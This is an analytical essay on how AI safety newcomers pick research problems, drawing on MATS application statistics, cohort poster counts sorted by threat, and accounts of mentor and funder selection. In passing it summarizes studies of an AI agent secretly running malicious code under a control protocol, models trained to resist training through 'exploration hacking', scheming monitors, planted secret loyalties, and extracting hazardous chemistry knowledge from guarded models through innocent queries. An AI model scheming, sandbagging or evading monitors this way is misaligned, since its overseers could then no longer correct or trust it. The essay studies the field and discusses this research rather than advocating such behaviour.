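*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes how a funder of AI safety training asked people to list, without prompts, the four most important influences on their current career path. In 2023, 25% listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 12% listed an EA conference. Sixty per cent listed at least one programme or organization that the funder's own team funded. The funder has a stake in that result, but asking without prompts was a sensible precaution, and people also gave answers such as "my partner" and "inherent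 curiosity".

Both surveys predate *AI 2027*. They also record only the channel a person credits, and one channel can carry many kinds of material. Someone who credits a university group may have joined it after seeing a film about killer robots, or may have first read a takeover scenario at one of its meetings. Since July 2025, someone who answers "80,000 Hours" may mean the *AI 2027* video.

Esben Kran and a colleague made the closest attempt to connect first exposure with later priorities, in a survey they circulated on LessWrong. They asked people where they had first come across AI safety, what they had thought of it, and how they ranked a list of AI problems. They hoped for about 100 responses. *Seeking survey responses* later announced a revised version. One reader gave up on the original because he had "no clue" when he first heard about AI safety, having picked it up gradually. If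 that is common, many people cannot reliably say which story they met first.

No public dataset links the first story a person heard about AI risk to the research problem they later chose. Courses and fellowships could easily build one by asking on their application forms what first got people interested, then matching the answers to the projects they chose. They should ask as early as possible, before applicants learn which answers sound respectable.

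### Did applications surge?

If *AI 2027* brought many people into the field, applications to fellowships should have risen after it came out. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five cohorts. Summer cohorts recruit mainly in the months before summer and winter cohorts mainly in autumn, so comparing each cohort with the same season's cohort a year earlier is more informative.

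| Cohort | Ran in | Stories available to applicants | Completed applications | Change on same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | summer 2024 | neither | 1,184 | – |
| 7 | winter 2024–25 | neither | 878 | – |
| 8 | summer 2025 | *AI 2027*, published around the time of applications | 1,454 | +23% |
| 9 | winter 2025–26 | *AI 2027* and the video | 1,296 | +48% |
| 10 | summer 2026 | *AI 2027* and the video | 2,210 | +52% |

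Cohort 9, the first to recruit after the video, had 11% fewer applications than cohort 8, which seems to count against a surge, but 48% more than the previous winter's cohort. Year-on-year growth was faster after the story and video came out than in the only earlier comparison available. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with a field that was growing anyway while AI was constantly in the news.

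Interest had been rising for years before *AI 2027*. Applications to 80,000 Hours for career advice rose from 909 in 2020 to 5,663 in 2022 and 9,444 in 2024. Part of that growth probably came from advertising, on which 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over about two and a half years. In 2025, it concluded that the adverts were not attracting promising users cheaply enough and cut them back.

The biggest rise in the table, for cohort 10, is also the hardest to interpret because MATS changed its application process. In earlier cohorts, each stream (a mentor or mentor team with its own research topic) reviewed applicants separately. Cohort 10 had a single central review. Applicants first gave their background and picked broad tracks such as "empirical" or "policy and strategy", and only those who passed two rounds had to choose streams. An easier first step could have raised the number of completed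 applications even if public interest hadn't changed.

The education figures suggest that the form, or the way MATS recorded the answers, also changed. Applicants with doctorates fell from 28% of the pool for cohort 9 to 8% for cohort 10, which would mean a drop from about 360 people to about 180 while the total pool grew by 70%. But the four education levels add up to only 75% for cohort 10, compared with about 100% for each earlier cohort, so roughly a quarter of applicants seem to have no recorded level. The drop therefore doesn't show that many inexperienced people arrived from YouTube.

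The analysis's own table shows credentials rising up to cohort 9, with the bachelor's share of the pool falling from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share rising from 20% to 28%. Yet the analysis concludes that the pool has been drifting toward people with fewer credentials.

View counts are a poor guide to recruitment, because a video could fail to move nearly everyone who sees it and still have a large effect on a small field. Cohort 9 had 418 more applications than cohort 7. Suppose, implausibly, that the video caused the whole increase. It had 5.1 million views by September 2025, so that would be roughly one application for every 12,000 views. Yet those 418 people would make up almost a third of cohort 9's applicants.

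80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 contains another sign of a broader audience. Organizations that hire through the 80,000 Hours job board reported more low-quality candidates from it than in 2024, although their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. 80,000 Hours also learned of about 181 new placements through the board, a category that includes places at MATS. So there is a route from video to job board to fellowship, but the number of people who have taken it is unknown.

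### What introductory courses add

Many newcomers take a short course after they first hear a story about AI risk and before they start their first project. The course can broaden or narrow their picture of the risks.

BlueDot Impact runs some of the best-known AI safety courses. The description of its earlier *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, an intensive five-day introduction, presented the central question as how to build AI systems that are controllable, interpretable and aligned with our intentions. That framing assumes the danger comes from the AI system, so it leaves out the risk that people use an obedient AI to seize power.

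The newer six-week course has more on specific dangers. A graduate's outline of the 2025 version, *Technical AI Safety*, includes safer training methods, evaluations, and deception and scheming, the topic closest to misaligned takeover. The training part covers research showing that a small amount of poisoned data can affect models of any size. This also matters for secret loyalties, since an insider could use poisoned data to plant one. The evaluations part covers tests of worst-case behaviour and Anthropic's policy for managing risk as models grow more capable, which could apply to misuse as well as takeover.

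Neither outline lists gradual disempowerment. A topic list is weaker evidence than a full set of readings, and a course on technical methods would be expected to cover little about taxes or democratic institutions. But a newcomer who took only this course after reading *AI 2027* would spend much of it on detection and testing tools like those in the story, and might reasonably conclude that AI safety consists of these tools.

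A third course, BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*, is also five days long but has a wider scope. Participants discuss the technology's effects on humanity and "examine potential futures". A group that compares several futures has a reason to ask which is most likely, a question people tend to neglect when they are given a single gripping scenario.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a good source of these stories for newcomers. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or many control it. In one scenario, progress stalls by 2027. One ending is a "bright winter" of cheap and useful tools. In the other, a late breakthrough leads a company to release a powerful model openly, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. Another scenario,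 "Big AI", can end with a handful of firms so powerful that governments can't challenge them.

These are vivid narratives too, with dates and invented companies, but they dramatize misuse and corporate power as well as loss of control. The think tank wrote them for policymakers, so they may not reach many future researchers. Readers also have to read more than one of the ten endings to see these different risks. Someone who stops after one has read a single story, just like a reader of *AI 2027*.

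### Shared reading and close networks

People who never saw *AI 2027* on their own may still meet it, or something like it, soon after joining the field. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. They examine web forums, career advising, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that community-building and research reinforce each other.

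Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums on AI and the future of humanity, and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a real path, but the student is a composite, so the example doesn't show how common that path is.

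*AI 2027* fits their account well. It is a forecast, so it is part of the community's research, and its authors also use it to recruit. The student in the example encounters a story, a social circle and a career plan at almost the same time, and would have trouble separating their effects even the next day.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws on this study to warn that close-knit networks, shared jargon and reliance on reputation could produce a monoculture. Navaie also coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but the result is at least consistent with a field where people often rely on trust. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their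 own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

Shared reading, like a mentor's influence, makes it harder to compare newcomers who joined because of a story with those who did not. If a campus group discusses *AI 2027* in its second week, even a student who joined because a friend asked will have read it before applying for anything. Few newcomers are likely to have avoided the popular stories entirely, so researchers would do better to compare groups or course cohorts with different reading lists.

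### People who come from other careers

Besides students, newcomers include a growing group of experienced professionals from government, law, technology, health care and other fields, according to 2026 interviews with 18 such professionals trying to move into AI safety and 7 people who lead organizations or recruit for them. The professionals had about 15 years of experience on average, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

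Their reasons for the move included concern about existential and catastrophic risk and a wish to use their experience on a problem that mattered. Some also felt more responsible because they had become parents, had reached a later stage of their careers or worked close to the technology. The concern about catastrophe could have come from a story, but it could equally have come from the news, an argument or a colleague, and it is no more about takeover than about the other threats.

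Five interviewees said public discussion of AI risk was reaching people well outside the existing community. They also said job losses in government, charities and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for meaningful work. Layoffs could therefore partly explain a rise in applications in 2025 or 2026. The interviewees were an unusual group, since most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about hiring in AI safety.

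Newcomers often found it harder to get in than they had expected. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that favour candidates who know the community, such as which events they have attended and whether they know the vocabulary. Someone who has spent months reading the field's forums and scenarios will find these questions easier than a civil servant with twenty years of relevant experience. Stories and shared reading may therefore affect who gets a place as well as what they want to work on.

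Seven of the professionals said they could no longer keep investing in the move. A study of only successful applicants would miss people like them and whatever problems they had hoped to work on.

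## What fellowship and course cohorts work on

MATS fellows tend to choose similar projects, but the pattern depends on whether we count methods or threats. Since 2023, the most common method has changed from evaluations to interpretability and then to oversight research. Threats are easiest to count for the summer 2025 cohort, where most projects with a clear purpose concern AI systems that misbehave, and only two of 63 concern human takeover or gradual disempowerment.

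### MATS before *AI 2027*

The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows. About a third of their final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model.

In the next cohort, interpretability was by far the most common topic. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of presentations featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability filled the first day of the two-day closing symposium.

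Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave a different breakdown of the same cohort in the comments. By his count, 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, 17% on oversight and control, 8% on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and act) and 3% on formal verification. Some talks probably featured interpretability without being mainly about it, which would explain the gap between 52% and 44%. Since two counts of the same cohort differ by eight points, small differences between cohorts don't mean much.

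The change from summer to winter was much bigger than that. Mechanistic interpretability's share nearly doubled, while the share for evaluations and demonstrations roughly halved. In a cohort of about 60 people, a few large streams can cause a swing like this. Neel Nanda's interpretability stream had ten of the 63 winter fellows.

MATS concluded that it was supporting too much interpretability research. Rocket and colleagues compared their cohort of about 60 with a field of about 500 technical researchers, and noted that backing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the field. They planned to reduce mechanistic interpretability work and add evaluations, oversight and governance.

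The summer 2024 cohort had about 90 fellows and, according to MATS, at least four governance mentors. For winter 2024–25, MATS deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability and increased evaluations and oversight. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* describes the same shift among that winter's mentors. The shift looks a little smaller in their count of fellows, because interpretability mentors took on more fellows and governance mentors took on fewer.

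*Ctrl-Z*, a paper by fellows from the winter 2024–25 cohort and their co-authors, tests ways to stop an AI agent that secretly tries to download and run malicious code while doing system administration. When an action looks suspicious, their method has the agent generate several versions of it, which makes it easier to block malicious actions and detect that the agent is attacking. The best variant of the method cut the success rate of attacks from 58% to 7% and reduced a harmless agent's performance by 5%.

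The other paper is about misuse. A fellow and several co-authors asked well-guarded AI models innocent questions about chemistry, then trained an open model on the answers. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading model on hazardous chemical tasks.

That cohort's main research phase ended in March 2025, and *AI 2027* came out on 3 April. So MATS fellows were studying AI systems that turn against their operators before they could have read the story.

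### The cohorts since *AI 2027*

The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. MATS (2025) published a short abstract of each poster the fellows presented, grouped by research track. The five tracks other than security had 63 posters.

| Track | Posters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 | 33% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 22% |
| Interpretability | 11 | 17% |
| Agency (how agents behave and cooperate) | 9 | 14% |
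| Governance and strategy | 8 | 13% |

Interpretability's share has fallen far below the 44% recorded in winter 2023–24. The older figure counts fellows and the current one counts posters, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Oversight and control is now the largest track, with only a third of the posters, so the cohort is fairly well spread across methods.

Less detail is available on the cohorts since then. The winter 2025–26 cohort had 87 fellows, and MATS (2026) selected spotlight talks that include one on drawing out hidden behaviours in language models and another on uncovering misaligned ones. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows. MATS lists the cohort's topics as interpretability, control, evaluations, governance, cybersecurity and agent foundations, but doesn't say how many fellows worked on each.

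The autumn 2026 cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December, added two tracks, one in biosecurity and one in founding and field-building. Biosecurity is the only track named after a kind of harm, and it makes misuse much more visible in the programme. MATS describes one stream on protective equipment and shelters against engineered pathogens, one on detecting and tracing biological threats, and one that models which pandemic defences are worth the money if AI makes attacks easier.

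Even here, the threat isn't always misuse, since the stream on protective equipment is also open to research into how AI systems might use bioweapons in a takeover, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Another autumn stream offered projects that build on *AI 2027*, either by writing more scenarios or by looking for ways to influence the decisions in them, so a newcomer who loved the story could apply to work on it. No track in this cohort is named after human takeover or gradual disempowerment, nor is any of the seven that MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists for winter 2027. Projects on either topic could still fit under strategy or policy.

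### What applicants want to work on

Applications should show what newcomers want better than placements do, because fellows can only take the places on offer. Of the 108 people who accepted a place for summer 2026, only 40 (37%) joined their first-choice stream, according to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* (2026).

That figure comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May. It is on a different website from MATS's, so it may not be an official publication, although whoever wrote it had MATS's anonymized application records. It also has mistakes. For example, the text of *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) says that oversight streams weight mathematical ability "strongly negative", but the table shows a small positive weight. The simple counts are probably more reliable than the interpretations, but should still be treated as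 provisional.

*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) counts 2,203 applicants, excluding seven duplicates. They could choose more than one track and chose about 1.6 on average.

| Track | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% |
| Theory | 687 | 31% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% |

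Applicants to MATS clearly prefer experiments to policy. This is bad for work on gradual disempowerment, since most of the proposed remedies are political or economic. It provides almost no evidence about the balance between the other threats, because an experiment could be about takeover, secret loyalties or bioweapons. MATS is best known for technical research, so people who want to work on policy may apply elsewhere.

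At the final stage, applicants chose particular streams. The analysis groups most of the empirical streams into three areas.

| Area | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | about 76 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | about 64 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | about 48 |

Dangerous-capability evaluations attracted the most people in total, while interpretability attracted the most per stream (604 ÷ 8 ≈ 76). The per-stream figure does not show that newcomers want more interpretability places than MATS offers. The 604 counts each person once, even if they applied to all eight streams, so dividing by the number of streams makes areas with many streams look less popular. If 1,059 people each applied to every stream, all the streams would be equally popular, but the same division would give 132 people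 per stream for interpretability and 81 for oversight.

The counts also leave out three streams that dropped out and Nanda's, which has its own selection process. Nanda has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, so including his applicants might well raise the interpretability figure. To compare the areas properly, we would need the number of applications each stream received.

The three areas share many applicants, since their counts add up to 1,930, far more than the number of people who applied. The size of the overlap depends on which of the analysis's two totals is right. *B1* has 804 people reaching the final stage, while *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* (2026) counts 1,059 who applied to at least one stream.

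We can work out the smallest possible overlap by assuming that everyone applied in either one area or all three. If N people applied and x of them applied in all three areas, then

3x + (N − x) = 1,930, so x = (1,930 − N) ÷ 2

If N = 804, x is 563, or 70% of applicants. If N = 1,059, x is about 436, or 41%. The larger total seems safer because it comes from the stream applications. The true overlap is probably higher than 41%, because some people will have applied in exactly two areas and others in none of the three. But a stream called Shard counts as both interpretability and oversight, so a person who applied only to Shard appears in two areas.

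Of the 1,059 applicants, 594 (56%) applied to six or more streams, and only 219 (21%) applied to one or two. Stronger candidates tended to apply to more streams.

The three areas are mostly methods, so a person who cares only about stopping an AI takeover could sensibly apply to study a model's internals, test its dangerous capabilities and build monitors to catch it misbehaving. Applying widely also improves the chance of getting a place. The applications therefore suggest that many newcomers are flexible about method, but they don't show how committed newcomers are to any one threat.

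### Programmes with a different mix

A policy worker who commented on the winter 2023–24 retrospective argued that fellows' interests depend on whom a programme selects. The commenter cited the ERA fellowship, where two thirds of fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance. At MATS, governance made up 13% of the summer 2025 posters.

Some of the projects in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025) also have little to do with the plot of *AI 2027*. One fellow, a lawyer and engineer, built a benchmark that tests whether AI violates the Fair Housing Act, an American law against discrimination in housing. Another fellow worked on AI advisers that could help people make wiser decisions. A third project, "Quantifying AI-Induced Civilizational Vulnerability", is about humanity handing over control to AI, which sounds close to gradual disempowerment. These projects show that some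 newcomers choose problems the popular stories leave out, though three examples can't establish ERA's overall mix.

Fellows at GovAI, a research organization focused on AI governance, all work on governance, so they form a single cluster by method. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes a three-month programme for early-career people and for experienced professionals new to the field. Fellows can choose their topics within governance, though. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) reports that they work on a governance project "of their choice", and that some continued earlier work while others tried something entirely new. A governance project can address any of the four threats, so GovAI would be a good place to look for newcomers' own priorities.

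MATS cohorts may not represent newcomers as a whole. If people interested in policy go to ERA or GovAI and people who like experiments go to MATS, each cohort's choice of problems will look clustered even if newcomers' choices overall are not.

### The same projects sorted by threat

The 63 posters from summer 2025 can also be sorted by the harm they address, though this takes some judgement because most abstracts are only one to three sentences long. In the table below, a poster counts toward AI takeover if its title or abstract describes an AI deliberately working against the people overseeing it, for example by sabotaging code, hiding its reasoning, underperforming on purpose or behaving differently when it recognizes a test. Posters on AI control also count, because that research assumes the model may be hostile.

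"Other misbehaviour" means the AI does something its developers don't want, without clearly working against them. The most common example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Posters that mention no particular harm count as "unclear".

| Track | AI takeover | Other misbehaviour | Misuse | Human takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
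| Oversight and control | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Agency | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Governance and strategy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **17** | **3** | **1** | **1** | **24** |

The cohort's posters concentrate on one threat, although they looked fairly balanced by method. Of the 22 posters that fit one of the four threats, 17 (77%) are about AI takeover. Of the 39 posters with an identifiable harm, 34 are about takeover or something else an AI might do against its developers' wishes.

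A typical takeover poster is about "exploration hacking", in which a model might resist being changed by trial-and-error training by avoiding the actions that the training is supposed to reward. The fellows trained models to do this in order to study it. Another team built monitors to detect scheming from an AI agent's actions alone.

Two of the three misuse posters come from the oversight and control track, so counting posters by method would not show that they concern misuse. One fellow removed dangerous material from a model's training data. Another tried to confine particular knowledge to separate parts of a model so that developers could switch it on only when needed, using knowledge of French as a harmless test case. The third poster, from the governance track, argues that falling training costs will put offensive weapons technology within reach of more groups and countries.

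Gideon Futerman's poster on gradual disempowerment is about how humans could permanently lose power even if they could still shut AI systems down. Alex Kastner's poster on human takeover describes a scenario in which the chief executive of the leading AI company plants secret loyalties in its models and later seizes power.

Kastner's scenario is a branch of *AI 2027*, and his mentor was Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story. Lifland also mentored two of the other posters. Steven Veld wrote another branch, in which the race between American companies is closer and a misaligned AI can resist shutdown. Brendan Halstead worked on forecasting how long countries could trust a treaty to pause AI development. Halstead and Kastner then helped write a new forecasting model to follow up *AI 2027* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025).

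This is the most direct link between *AI 2027* and newcomers' research, and it doesn't fit the simple version of the hypothesis. No company CEO seizes power in the story, yet it led to a poster about a CEO takeover, the only poster on human takeover. A vivid narrative can apparently lead newcomers to a threat it plays down, at least when its authors are supervising them. But the direct effect was small, at three of 63 posters.

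AI takeover could reasonably account for between about a quarter and two thirds of the cohort's work, depending on how the unclear posters are counted. Eight of the 11 interpretability posters mention no particular harm. They cover subjects such as which sentences in a model's reasoning matter most, or how a model settles into its role as an assistant. Such work is often justified as a way to detect hidden goals. If all eight count toward takeover, the total rises from 17 posters to 25, or 40% of the 63. Adding the 17 posters on other misbehaviour brings it to 42, or 67%.

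Human takeover would still account for only five posters, or 8%, if all four unclear governance posters were counted under it. Those four include one on AI companies that withhold information about risks and one on verifying what a data centre is computing, and work on either topic might help prevent a coup. The summer 2025 cohort therefore did cluster, more around misbehaving AI systems than around any single method.

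MATS chose ten of the teams with posters to give spotlight talks, based on research plans they had written during the programme. Five of the ten talks were about AI takeover under the strict definition, compared with 27% of the posters. With only ten talks, the difference could easily be chance.

MATS has better data than these abstracts. Halfway through the programme, it has required fellows to submit a research plan that describes the threat model behind their project and a theory of change for addressing it. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded the plans, and the median score for the threat model was 15 out of 20, so most fellows could explain what they were trying to prevent. An anonymous tally of those threats by cohort would be far more reliable than sorting posters. It still wouldn't show why fellows chose their projects, since someone who picked a project for its mentor could easily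 find a threat to justify it five weeks later.

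## How mentors, funders and feasibility shape the choice

A fellow can work on a threat only if a mentor offers or accepts a project on it, somebody pays for the work, and the project can produce results within a few months. Any of these conditions could have tilted the summer 2025 posters toward misbehaving AI systems, even if no fellow had read a story about AI. But mentors and funders read such stories too, so the stories could also influence newcomers through them.

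### How much say fellows have

In summer 2023, MATS asked its fellows how much control they had over their research direction. About a quarter said they had total creative control, another quarter worked on an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the other half were somewhere in between. The 60 fellows worked with 15 mentors on about a dozen research agendas, so even a fellow with total control had probably joined a mentor who had already settled on a general direction.

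The following winter, according to Rocket and colleagues, mentors most often "shaped" their fellows' research, while some assigned topics or offered a list. A mentoring team from New York University let fellows choose a project at the start or propose their own, as long as it matched the mentors' interests.

Fellows often welcomed this guidance. One said their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor, because the mentor's advice about directions was consistently good. Another, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, thought this was great for intellectual freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved.

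These answers don't cover the earlier choice of where to apply. Someone who wanted to prevent an AI takeover could have picked a mentor for that reason and then happily accepted an assigned project. That choice is limited too, since most summer 2026 fellows did not get their first-choice stream. Still, a story can probably affect which mentors a newcomer applies to more than which project they do after arriving.

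### The chain of trust

If mentors have this much influence, it matters who picks them. Ryan Kidd mostly picked the mentors for MATS's second programme, in 2022. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that he largely chose people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the office where he was based. As the programme grew to 60 places, this began to seem arbitrary to him. He worried about "massive founder effects", meaning that what a young field emphasizes early can shape it for a long time. MATS also worried about unintentionally steering the field when it cut back on interpretability.

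MATS now uses what it calls a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects. Staff have some input at every stage. For winter 2024–25, the process went as follows:

1. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grant-makers.
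2. Eighty-seven would-be mentors applied, describing their experience and the projects they might supervise.
3. The advisors rated them, concentrating on applicants in their own fields. The median applicant had four reviewers.
4. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, and paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas.
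5. MATS decided how many fellows each mentor could have. The mentors then chose their fellows.

The 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only about 80 places, little more than a third of what they wanted. Relatively few of the interpretability researchers became mentors, so the shift toward evaluations and oversight that winter had begun before the mentors chose any fellows.

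This is good evidence that the selection of mentors affects which methods newcomers use, but weaker evidence that it affects which threats they work on. An advisor who gives an oversight researcher 9 out of 10 may be worried about AI takeover, or may simply think the person does excellent work. MATS at first kept its advisors anonymous so that they would be candid, and a reader objected that summary statistics about them gave outsiders little to check. MATS later named some of them, but the names don't show how these advisors rank the threats.

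Competition for mentor places has since become tougher. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that 275 people applied to be mentors for one summer and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. With help from 30 advisors, it accepted the top 10% automatically and ruled out roughly the bottom 40%. That makes about 55 accepted mentors, about 27 of them accepted automatically, so staff had discretion over the other half. They looked at ratings of returning mentors from past fellows and staff. To choose new mentors, they listed research agendas they thought deserved a boost and looked for people to cover them.

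MATS deliberately works against clustering, at least among research agendas. A mentor with a promising project on gradual disempowerment could benefit from this even with middling ratings. But a mentor first has to apply with such a project and then attract suitable fellows. In summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because no applicant met their standards, so newcomers' interests and skills can also determine whether a topic gets worked on.

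### What funders influence

Funders influence which mentors are chosen even when they don't sit on the selection committee. Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of places for fellows depends on how much money MATS raises, which is "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program". Choosing mentors whom funders dislike would therefore mean fewer fellows.

On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd described a closer connection. He tried to understand how MATS's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made its decisions, and then to build a better version of that process. His selection committee included the top experts the funder consulted or would consult. The host, Jacob Haimes, was uneasy and suggested that MATS might be choosing mentors based on what brought in money. Kidd rejected that description. He said MATS had discussed kinds of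 research with Coefficient Giving more in the early days, but had chosen mentors without consulting it for at least two and a half years.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a funder doesn't need to give instructions if the programme already asks the experts the funder trusts. Consulting them may well improve mentor quality, but it also makes the funder's approval a less independent check. If those experts underrate a threat, work on it could lose out when MATS picks mentors and again when its alumni look for grants.

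Other funders might correct this. Kidd said that Longview Philanthropy, and perhaps the Navigation Fund, are more selective about the research they support because they want to fill the gaps that Coefficient Giving leaves, but that they have great difficulty finding good ones. He also thinks many things that deserve money don't get it, partly because it's hard to work out how to reach the funders' network of advisors. A neglected threat may therefore lack money, good proposals, or people who know whom to ask, and extra funding would solve only the first problem.

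Grant-makers have a more direct influence on what happens after the main programme. In winter 2023–24, 42 fellows applied for money to continue their work from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers. The fund gave grants to 30 of them. MATS also favoured applicants with outside funding when choosing who could join its own extension.

All this shows that funders can influence newcomers' choices, but not in which direction. Neither Kidd nor Rocket and colleagues describe a funder asking for more work on takeover or less on gradual disempowerment. Attributing the clustering to funders would require evidence that they prefer takeover projects to others of equal quality.

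### Does the threat come before the project?

Newcomers may choose a project first and only later consider which threat it addresses. Most MATS fellows have been working on a project for weeks by the time they have to name its threat model in their research plans. The explanation that vivid stories steer the choice assumes the opposite order, in which a newcomer worries about a threat and then looks for a way to reduce it.

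In summer 2023, fellows lost the most marks on the threat model and theory of change, and did better when explaining what they planned to do. We would expect this if many of them had started with a project. Most of the difference had gone by the next cohort, whose median scores were 15 out of 20 (75%) for the threat model and 32 out of 40 (80%) for both the theory of change and the planned activities.

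The improvement may reflect outside help and the need for funding rather than harder thinking about threats before the second group chose their projects. MATS ran a workshop and office hours on the plans that winter. It had also designed the assignment around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form, and many fellows reused their answers when applying for grants. A fellow with a project and a grant deadline has a strong reason to write a convincing threat model, whether or not that threat was why they chose the project.

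The programme's strategy discussions also came late. Rocket and colleagues describe a seven-week series of discussion groups during the research phase, with one week on how to prioritize AI safety research. By then fellows already had mentors and, in many cases, projects. The median fellow went to four of the seven meetings, and more than half would have preferred fewer. One fellow suggested holding more of them near the start, because sparing half a day became harder as deadlines approached. Another said their research manager had encouraged them to think about the "higher level motivation" for their research direction, which suggests that they already had the direction.

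Some people go much longer without spelling out the threats. In June 2025, someone who had known about AI safety for four years realized that they couldn't say concretely what the threats were, and that they had mistaken something closer to a vague anxiety for an answer. They then listed four threats in about ten minutes: a misaligned AI agent, economic disruption, misuse, and a world war fought with AI tools.

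The list changed a lot over the following year. In March 2026, while preparing a lecture, they put economic disruption under gradual disempowerment and war under misuse. In June they tried sorting the threats by whether the danger came from humans or AI, and by whether anyone in particular was in control. They noticed only then that misuse by a state or large company is a different problem from misuse by a small group. Restricting access to AI might stop the small group, but it could give the state or company even more of an advantage. This person took five years to separate something like human takeover from ordinary misuse.

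One person's experience can't show what is typical, but it suggests that a story might give someone a general sense of danger and a reason to join the field without giving them a ranking of threats. The choice of problem would then depend mainly on which project became available.

Low marks may reflect careless writing rather than threat models invented afterwards. Some fellows in 2023 neglected the plans because they already had funding, weren't applying for the extension, or had a mentor who told them to concentrate on research. If a mentor has built a whole stream around a threat, a fellow who joins it is working on a project chosen for its effect on that threat, even if the fellow struggles to explain it. Even a justification written afterwards, in week five, can change what happens in week six if the fellow discovers that the project wouldn't help.

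A simple survey could distinguish these possibilities. MATS could ask applicants to rank the threats before they see any projects, and again when they submit their plans. If fellows mostly choose threats to fit their projects, the threats their projects address should rise in the second ranking. If concern about particular threats guides their choice of project, the first ranking should predict the project, even among people with similar skills and offers.

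### Easy problems and visible results

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is the best-known argument that feasibility determines research choices. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argues that most alignment researchers work on problems where progress is easy and largely neglect the problems that will decide whether humanity survives.

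His main explanation is a selection process, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who enter a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, realizes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a human judges. He carries on, and funders keep paying him, because he produces small results that are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether he has made humanity safer.

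A simple example shows how strong this process could be, even if no one prefers the easier problem. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. After their first grant, 80% of those on the easy problem have enough results to continue, compared with 20% of those on the hard one. That leaves 40 people on the easy problem and 10 on the hard one. After another round at the same rates, 32 and 2 remain, so 94% of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem.

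Wentworth adds that people also "flinch" from hard problems. His third newcomer, Carol, briefly sees the real difficulty, has no idea where to begin, and turns back to something easier. She then justifies the choice, for example by saying that the easier version will help with near-term systems. Wentworth thinks people in her position most often don't consider whether the easier work is useful, because those around them treat it as useful. He suspects something similar happens at AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to race ahead will adopt whichever view of safety is most compatible with racing.

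Many readers disagreed. One reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* asked in a reply whether people really flinch, since the field rewards anyone who points out an important new difficulty. Another answered that people used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat. A third, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years, said the vast majority were doing comfortable work with clear outputs. These are impressions, though, and a person who looks comfortable may have considered the harder problems and rejected them.

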